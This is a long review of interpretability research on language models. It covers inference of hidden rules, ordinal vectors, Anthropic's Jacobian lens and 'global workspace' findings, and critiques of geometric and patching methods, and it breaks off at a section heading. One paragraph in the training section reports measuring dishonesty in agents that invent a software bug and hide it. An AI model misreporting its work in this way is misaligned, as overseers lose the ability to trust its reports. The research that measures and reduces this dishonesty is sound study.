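Lepori and colleagues gave the rule test to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

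### Inferring that a rule has changed

A model that copies the word that came next last time will be wrong when the correct answer reverses. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a neuroscience task with such reversals. In each trial, the model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chooses left or right. It earns $25 or $5 for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. From time to time a hidden context switches, and the correct choice reverses for all four words. A learner that infers the switch can change all its answers after one mistake, while one that memorises each word separately has to relearn all four.

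The researchers classified a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first different word after a mistake. They then compared how the models represented the hidden context in sessions with and without inference, using two measures:

- They trained a linear classifier to identify the context using two of the words and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was 85.0% with inference and 75.4% without.
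- They measured whether changing the context shifts the activation in the same direction for every word. If "baf" moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and "teq" from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the shifts are parallel and the score is 1. The average score was 0.50 with inference and 0.41 without.

The words themselves were almost perfectly decodable in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the context.

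Zeng and Wang then trained the models to predict text from other sessions of the task. This increased the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the context shifts more parallel. In a separate experiment, they trained the original models only to make these shifts parallel, along with the corresponding shifts for choices and rewards. This raised the share to 43.2%. Applying this second kind of training to the middle layers improved accuracy after a switch by 17 percentage points, and applying it to the higher layers improved it by 21. The improvement from training the lower layers was 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

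This is causal evidence that training the geometry can improve inference. But the training used labels for the hidden context, so it may also have taught the models to track the context better, and the layout may account for only part of the improvement.

### Finding a fact by its place in a list

The facts in a prompt also come in an order. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and recorded the activation at the end of a question about one of the facts. Zhou subtracted the activation for the question about Alice from the one for the question about Bob, averaged the difference over many lists, and called the result the ordinal vector.

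Reversing the list tests whether the vector represents a change from one name to another or from the first fact to the second. In Qwen2.5-7B, the change in activation for new names had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the ordinal vector. When the facts were in the opposite order, the same switch from Alice to Bob gave a vector pointing the other way, with a similarity of −0.93. Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same reversal.

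When one fact in a list names two people, the order of names no longer matches the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people in Carol's position, the activation was closer to the usual one for the second fact than to the one for the third in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

Zhou then used ordinal vectors to steer the models on new lists of four facts, with different names and foods. Adding the vector from fact 1 to fact 2, for example, should make a model asked about the first person answer with the second person's food. In another test, Zhou replaced the whole activation with one from a question about a different list. If the activation encodes only a position in the list, the model should answer with the food at that position in its own list.

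| Model | Ordinal vector | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 51.3% |

Random vectors of the same length succeeded in at most 0.01% of cases. The vector comes from other lists and contains no information about the new foods, so this is strong evidence that the models use order of mention. The effect is limited to certain layers. In Gemma, a smaller version of the test succeeded 44.3% of the time at layer 22 and never at layer 23. When the facts appeared in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between them, the success rate was 44.5% for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama.

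Representations of the places in a list form an ordered chain in a low-dimensional subspace, somewhat like the subspace for item positions in GPT-2. In lists of up to eight facts, later places were closer together, and steering towards the first fact worked best. Zhou suggests that this crowding may help explain why models often have trouble retrieving information from the middle of a long prompt.

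The chain is similar across prompts, whereas Ransome found that the subspace containing the grid changed when the same words had different positions. A model has to build the grid from each new walk, but during training it can learn a reusable way to represent order. Zhou saw this happen in early versions of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion training tokens, the activations for questions depended on the person's name. By 42 billion, they depended on the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

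## Directions for upcoming words in the middle and late layers

Most of the structures described so far arrange the values of one concept, such as months, character counts or positions in a list. Models also have a structure with one direction for each token in their vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models use such directions to hold intermediate results, even when the words never appear in the answer. The paper mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5.

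### From a nudge to a word

To make a prediction, a model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this matrix to activations from earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. The method assumes that all layers represent a word in the same way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some models, and proposed training a correction for each layer so that the layer's prediction matches the model's final output.

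The Jacobian lens calculates the correction from cause and effect:

1. Nudge one entry of the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and measure how fast each entry of the final layer's activation changes, at that position and every later one.
2. Do this for every entry. Mathematicians call the resulting table of rates a Jacobian. In practice, backpropagation computes it without any actual nudges.
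3. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
4. Multiply the unembedding W_U by the average. Each row of the result is the direction for one token at layer ℓ.

In symbols, with t′ ≥ t,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

v_w = the row for token w in W_U J_ℓ

For example, suppose activations have two entries. A nudge to the first entry at an earlier layer changes the second entry at the final layer by twice as much, and a nudge to the second entry changes the first entry at the final layer by the same amount. If the unembedding rows are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "ant", their directions at the earlier layer are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) then scores 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". The logit lens would give scores of 1 and 3, wrongly ranking "ant" above "spider".

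Averaging over later positions matters because a model often retrieves information before using it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Versions of the lens that measure only the effect on the current position do little better than the logit lens.

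The tuned lens has a different weakness. It tends to skip to the answer. On one question, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together can span the whole activation space. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, typically at most 25, with positive weights. This set is a collection of cones rather than a flat subspace. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

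### Replacing France with China

To test whether the model uses the directions, the researchers exchanged the strengths of two of them:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V contains the two directions, c contains the activation's strengths along them, and σ swaps those strengths. If an activation has strength 5 for "France" and 1 for "China", the swap makes them 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

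The researchers made this swap at every token position, across a band of middle layers, in prompts such as "the capital of France is". The model answered with China's capital. The same swap also changed its answers about the country's language and continent, so several computations use the same direction.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the intended answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials (53%). The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. It failed most often when the original word's direction was only weakly present, which could mean that the model represents those concepts in another way.

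In a harder test, the swapped word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate word ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer ("8"). This suggests that the model computes the animal first, and that the effect of swapping "spider" isn't just due to its direction containing part of the direction for "8".

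Without using the lens, the researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the smaller part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's strengths in the J-space at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. This is strong evidence that a small part of the representation has most of the effect on these answers.

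### Tasks that bypass the directions

In some tasks, a model uses the same information without relying on these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
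| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a word with the lens doesn't show that the model uses that word for the current task. Results were similar across eight passages.

Line breaking gives an even clearer contrast. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number directions didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" (forty) to "S" (sixty). A model can therefore keep a count in one form for breaking lines and convert it to another when a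 question requires it.

Removing the ten strongest directions at each position across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

### Where the middle layers begin and end

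To compare layers, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they made a table K of the similarities between the directions for every pair of tokens, after subtracting the average direction. CKA measures how well two such tables match:

CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The numerator of CKA multiplies matching entries in the two tables and adds up the products. Rotating all of a layer's directions together doesn't change its table, so CKA compares how the words are arranged rather than their coordinates.

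In Sonnet 4.5, the layers formed three blocks. In the first block, roughly the first third of the model, the lens mostly gave noise. In the middle block, from about 38% to 92% of the depth, the lens's top words often persisted across several tokens. In the last block, the words increasingly matched the model's next prediction. The researchers write that some other models had more gradual transitions, and that sampling only some of the layers made the boundaries between blocks look sharper than they were.

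They also tested the first boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it was usually close to one country or the other. *Spokes, not a Ring* found similar behaviour for points between two weekdays.

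The middle layers have a limited capacity, with about 25 directions active above chance at a typical position. When the input was a list of unrelated words, the lens found only about six of them at any position, even across all the middle layers combined. It could find many more words when they were related, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the input. In a list of animals, the active directions therefore seem to represent the category more than the specific animals already listed.

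### Training and open models

The structure already exists in a base model, before the model is trained to be an assistant, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did not determine when it forms during that earlier training.

Assistant training changes which words the lens shows. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the assistant model at a position before the end of the message. At the same position in the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

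In another experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted and asked to, then tested it without interrupting. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. This links the words a model learns to say in one situation with the directions it uses in another.

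It is less clear why intermediate results use word directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this is convenient because a model can act only by producing tokens. Nanda adds that many parts of a model need to use the same direction for each concept, and the direction that leads to saying the word is a natural choice. No one has directly tested either explanation yet.

Nanda and two colleagues also built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages. Their preliminary results were mixed:

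- Swaps changed the words the model reported, but only weakly.
- The experiments on multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes worked, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says that errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures.
- On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. The evidence that the model computes the intermediate step first therefore didn't carry over to Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions.
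- The layers formed four or five overlapping blocks, which were less distinct than those in Sonnet 4.5.

A more informal study, *J-space, open models*, compares the directions across models. Its author, Elie, calls the work "vibe coded", with an AI model running most of the experiments and writing most of the text. On 4,096 common tokens, CKA scores between different models at the same relative depth were about 0.5 to 0.7. Two separate measurements of the same model scored about 0.997. Different models therefore seem to arrange words in partly similar ways.

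Despite this similarity, a direction from one model may not work in another. CKA ignores rotation, so two models could have identical tables while the direction for "France" in one pointed towards something unrelated in the other. Transferring a direction would require a map between the two activation spaces. In Nanda's replication, the procedure for finding the directions transferred to Qwen, but the team computed new directions for that model.

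Elie also measured how long a nudge affects the output. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the effect of a nudge in the middle layers kept declining. In passages of 128 tokens, it barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens after the nudge, which had looked like evidence that those layers keep information available for longer. In a Qwen model, the effect after 96 tokens was 26% of its size after 12 in the long passages, compared with 56% in the short ones. Nudges in early layers had longer-lasting effects than those in the middle layers, so long-lasting influence isn't specific to the middle block.

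### Angles and lengths in late layers

Whether a word's direction affects the next prediction also depends on the layer. In the three models Haim and McNamee studied, there is a transition about two-thirds of the way through, after which steering works only at the last token. To examine what changes there, they separated the angle between activations from their lengths.

They used 1,000 short Wikipedia passages of 15 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 500 to 600 tokens. For every pair of passages in a set, they compared the activations at the fourth-last token and measured how much the two next-token predictions differed. In early layers, the angle between activations did not correlate with this difference. After the transition, activations separated by larger angles led to less similar predictions. Shuffling the words removed any consistent relationship.

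Straight-line distance was a poor guide to predictions because it also depends on length:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

Two activations that point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 3 are 2 apart. Two activations of length 1 at right angles are only 1.41 apart, although they may lead to very different predictions. When every passage ended in the same token, a full stop, straight-line distance did follow the predictions in later layers. Length therefore seems to vary mainly with the token and its context.

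Haim and McNamee then tested angles and lengths separately on 144 questions about months. With answers restricted to the twelve months, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95% correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%. For the angle test, they replaced an activation's direction with the average direction for another month and restored its original length. This changed the predicted month when done at the last token in the later layers, but had little effect in any layer at the tokens that named the starting month or the interval. Changing only the length had almost no effect anywhere. Questions about weekdays and clock times gave the same pattern.

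The length test fails partly because these models rescale activations before the unembedding. Even without rescaling, doubling an activation's length would turn logits of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, which would raise the top token's probability without changing which token ranks first.

The angle test's failure in early layers is harder to interpret because the test and ordinary steering differ in more than whether they preserve length. Ordinary steering keeps the rest of the activation, whereas the angle test replaces the activation's whole direction.

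The transition in these models comes much later than the point where the Jacobian lens starts to produce readable words in Sonnet 4.5. The two results come from different models, and the lens identifies words that could affect any later position, while the angle test concerns only the next token.

### What earlier work had already found

A commenter on a critical blog post, who works in AI research, called the workspace paper a standard interpretability result. In the commenter's view, any network that reasons in several steps needs readable directions for intermediate values, and the word "workspace" adds no predictions. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

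The paper cites close precedents. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate answer to two-step questions in middle layers, and changed the final answer by patching along the directions they found. Wendler and colleagues found English words in middle layers when models processed other languages. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same structure.

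They reply that the new lens works better. It recovered known intermediate words more reliably in all six groups of prompts they tried, although its advantage over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest. Removing its directions disturbed the answers to these questions roughly twice as much as removing the older lenses' directions did. Researchers can also apply the new lens to weights to interpret neurons.

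The objection is fair about the general idea, and Nanda says he already expected models to have something like a working memory. But earlier work did not show that a small part of a concept's representation produces most of the effect, or that the model breaks lines without using the number directions it uses to report a count. Neither result follows just from the need to store intermediate values.

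### The comparison with human awareness

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work without awareness, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a workspace that all of these processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces its research by comparing it to this theory. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. It claims only that the J-space shares several functions with conscious access in humans, such as report, deliberate control and flexible reasoning.

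In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel objects to the comparison. He argues that the lens measures reportability, because it selects directions by their effect on the words the model outputs, and that most of the other properties follow from this. If a theory identifies consciousness with reportable information and is tested using reports, no test could refute it. Hoel also criticises the boundary between the middle and final layers, which the researchers admit they chose somewhat after the fact, and cites an informal analysis of open models that shows no sharp three-part structure.

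The circularity is clearest in the experiments where the model names a swapped word. It is less of a problem for the language experiment, because the swap could have changed how the Spanish passage continued but did not. The missing blocks in open models weaken the claim that language models in general have this structure, though Elie describes an early, a middle and a late block in Qwen3-1.7B. The swaps are still just as useful as evidence about computation, which doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

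Neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, are more positive. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a "landmark in consciousness research" because it gives the theory a mechanistic form that researchers can test. But they also stress that the brain sustains information through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes it through its layers once for each token. The model also has no body and no enduring memory of events.

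Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition the main property that still needs a full demonstration. Ignition is the sudden and competitive entry of information into the workspace. The experiment with mixed country names, which Anthropic added after their first draft, is partial evidence for it. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. If the comparison holds, early layers should respond gradually, while the directions in the J-space should switch on at a threshold.

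## When a geometric finding or an intervention misleads

Erik Hoel objected that the Jacobian lens builds its result into the measurement. Geometric findings in general face the same risk. A shape can come from how researchers process the vectors, and an intervention can change a model's output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### Right angles between categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for the hierarchy of word meanings in the unembedding, the matrix with one row per token. (They are not the Park and colleagues who put grids of words into prompts.) Most of their tests used Gemma-2B, a small open model whose unembedding rows have 2,048 entries.

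They started from what a direction for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the final activation should make every animal word more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The animal vector must then be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It must also be perpendicular to mammal minus animal, the part that "mammal" adds to "animal". These three vectors meet both conditions:

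- animal: (1, 0, 0)
- mammal: (1, 1, 0)
- bird: (1, 0, 1)

A category with several values forms a simplex, a flat-sided shape with one corner per value, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four.

Before measuring angles, the researchers whitened the rows:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ(y) is the row for token y, γ̄ is the average row and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. After whitening, the rows vary equally in every direction. The researchers then took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. For each category, they found a vector along which its words all have nearly the same value. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0, as predicted.

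They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. But at the last layer, the change in each token's logit is just the dot product of the added direction with that token's vector, so the test measures the same geometry again and provides no evidence about earlier layers.

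### The same picture from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, and on animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding. In both cases the plots again showed right angles and simplices.

The simplices would appear even if the points were random. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do.

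Random vectors in high dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular. If two vectors each have d entries, chosen at random from 1/√d and −1/√d, then both have length 1, and their cosine is the sum of d terms, each 1/d or −1/d with equal chance. Most of these terms cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size of about 1/√d. That is 0.58 for d = 3 but only 0.022 for d = 2,048, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

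This doesn't fully explain the parent-child result, because that result compares the parent vector with child minus parent, which itself contains the parent. If the parent is (1, 0) and an unrelated child is (0, 1), child minus parent is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. Random vectors would therefore give a strongly negative cosine, not 0.

What produces the 0 for nonsense categories is the overlap between word lists. Golechha and colleagues illustrate it with six tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. They call the first three tokens "bleggs" and the first one alone a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then:

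- blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first and third vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The categories mean nothing, yet the predicted right angle is exact. (The critics add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this particular relation, but the rule Park and colleagues use for a vector's length gives the average.)

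### Better baselines

In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several new ones.

The cosine was far from 0 when the researchers chose the parent at random. It stayed near 0 when they shuffled the token vectors among the words, which confirms that overlapping word lists are enough to produce a cosine near 0. They then estimated each category from a separately drawn 70% of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine for the shuffled vectors was now about −0.2, roughly nine times the chance level of 0.022 in magnitude, while the cosine for the real vectors stayed near 0.

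The six-token example shows why this works. If we compute the blegg vector from only the second and third tokens, it is (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0), and its cosine with lant − blegg is −0.58. A real category such as animals passes the test because its words in one sample resemble those in the other.

Another test does not use angles. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then scored the remaining 30% on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The remaining words scored close to 1, but after shuffling they scored close to 0.

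The two sides also disagreed about emotions. Golechha and colleagues reported that joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied that their plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, ten times the chance level, which makes sense for two concepts that share the parent "emotion". The critics acknowledged the improved controls but remained worried about steering with such vectors.

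According to the abstract of the ICLR 2025 critique, the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is fair for the simplices and the original angle test, but not for the test with separate samples.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Even when the structure is real, it doesn't show that the vectors are arranged this way so that the model can control categories separately. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory behind the circle of months to derive the same geometry from how often words appear together. Words that are close in the WordNet hierarchy co-occur more, and the effect falls roughly exponentially with distance.

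A simplified case has four words, in the order flower, tree, bird, fish. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 within a branch and 0.1 between plants and animals. The eigenvectors are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), each with eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

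After the constant pattern, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and weaker ones split each branch. All of these patterns are perpendicular to one another. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for larger trees with two branches at each fork. In word embeddings and in Gemma's unembedding, the leading patterns for many 15-word trees matched the prediction much better than those for shuffled words did.

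They then applied the parent-child test to artificial vectors built only from the exponential decline. The cosines were again close to 0, though not exactly 0. The near-right angles are real, but word counts are enough to produce them, so they give no reason to assume a special mechanism for hierarchies.

Tests on the unembedding are also limited to concepts that a single token can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to entities such as Babe Ruth, using maps from a child concept at an earlier layer to its parent at a later one. The paper separates two results that are easy to confuse: recovering or steering the parent, and the harder one of making an edit that fits the rest of the hierarchy. If an edit turns a baseball player into a novelist, for example, the model should also stop treating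 the person as an athlete.

### Patching through an unused path

Interventions meant to test whether a model uses a structure can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can produce exactly the predicted answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

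0 · (first unit) + 2 · (second unit) + 1 · (third unit)

Only the third unit affects the output in a normal run. The first varies with x but has no effect, and the second would have an effect if it changed, but it is always 0.

Now patch along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Let the original input be 1 and the other input 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the patch works as follows:

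1. The coordinates along the diagonal are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
2. Moving that far along the diagonal adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5.

A researcher would expect this result if the diagonal stored x, but patching either unit alone changes nothing. The diagonal combines two directions. The patch reads the information from the "disconnected" direction and changes the output through the "dormant" direction.

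A direction in an MLP's neuron activations can correlate with a property of the prompt without affecting the MLP's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last matrix of an MLP turns 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 independent directions have no effect on its output. Almost any property of the prompt will correlate with some of them.

The researchers tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and further experiments confirmed that it takes part in the computation. They consider patches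 in the residual stream less prone to the problem, which gives some reason to trust the calendar patches in Llama.

The same effect may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower even when that layer doesn't seem to store the relevant fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple weight edit of this kind, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant path.

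### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations will often extend into directions that later weights map to zero, because nothing in training prevents this. A method that discards such directions may discard correct explanations.

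Wu and colleagues use the same small network in their example. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that later weights ignore and patching only the rest. For the third unit, which carries x, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that the output then reaches only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1. If we rescale the same direction to that length, patching changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 · 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Rescaling removes the problem here, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the direction look worse. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test. The network has only one output number, which is too few for this test to tell the two directions apart.

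Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, was between 0% and 4.2% for the MLP directions, while GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original problems. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch shifted the logits, and a shift that rarely changes the answer would be unlikely to persuade anyone who looked at IIA.

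Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should cover. A dormant path is part of what the network can do, but showing that the network normally uses it to get its answers requires evidence that the path is active in ordinary runs. In the copying network, the second unit is never active in ordinary runs.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, to look for variables. Curved representations are a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

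For example, suppose a network computes "p and q" with a lookup table. Its hidden layer holds a single number, different for each input, and it outputs "true" only when that number is 2. Two different programs also compute "p and q". Program A keeps p and q separate until the end. Program B first checks whether p and q match, then outputs "true" if they do and p is true.

| p, q | Hidden number | Label for program A (p, q) | Label for program B (p, match) |
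|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 3 | false, false | false, yes |
| false, true | 0 | false, true | false, no |
| true, false | 1 | true, false | true, no |
| true, true | 2 | true, true | true, yes |

To swap a variable, we look up the current label, change one entry, and insert the hidden number for the new label. Under program A, if we start from "false, true" and take p from "true, false", the new label is "true, true". Its hidden number is 2, and the network outputs "true", which matches the program's output. Under program B, if we start from "true, false" and take the match from "false, false", the hidden number is again 2 and the output is correct. Both programs score 100% on every possible swap, even though the network has no separate place for any of these variables.

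A linear map can't do this, because the network has only one hidden number and a linear patch has to replace all of it. In the first swap, the patch would insert 1, and the network would output "false" where program A predicts "true".

The result becomes informative again only with an assumption about how networks encode information. One such assumption is that the map must be linear, which still allows circles because a circle lies in a plane that can be isolated with a rotation. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. Researchers can at least choose the type of map in advance and test the map on inputs they didn't use to fit it. A map that works like a lookup table would fail this test because it has no entries for new inputs.

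### Outside the normal range

The patched values (3, 2, 1) also could not come from any input, because the copying network's second unit is always 0 and its other two are always equal. Training therefore never prepared the later layers for them. An intervention in a language model can also produce a state outside the normal range, either by changing values too much or by combining values that never occur together. Steering in a straight line between weekdays does the latter when it passes through the middle of the loop.

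Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, measured how this affects a model's choice of language. The study covered seven models with about 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and generated 1.32 million outputs. For each layer, Srivastav ran principal component analysis (PCA) on activations from parallel sentences and picked the component d that best separated the two languages. Steering then computed

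h′ = h + αΔd

where Δ is the average distance between the languages along d. At α = 1, the average English activation moves to the average Chinese position. At α = 5, it overshoots by four times the original gap.

Adding a large vector might disrupt any model, so Srivastav compared the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. Steering away from Chinese reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without steering.

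The comparison with a random direction rules out the size of the push as the explanation, but it is a fairly weak test, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. An equal push along another direction in which real activations vary, such as the axis between two topics, would be a stricter test.

Ablation had a more limited effect. When Qwen was writing Chinese, removing the component in early and middle layers changed little. Only removing it at the last layer sharply reduced the share of Chinese characters, to 17.6%. The axis can control the output language even if information about the language is also stored elsewhere.

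Srivastav also gave the model 200 school science questions:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asks for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Steering at moderate strength | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Steering at high strength | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering is the best method in the table when judged only by language, but it leaves the model unable to answer any of the questions. Under moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so most of the lost accuracy came from formatting. Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model and direction at full depth. In all of them, strong enough steering in late layers, typically from about three-quarters of the way through the model, made the output repetitive or otherwise degenerate.

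### Repairing a skill or changing a label

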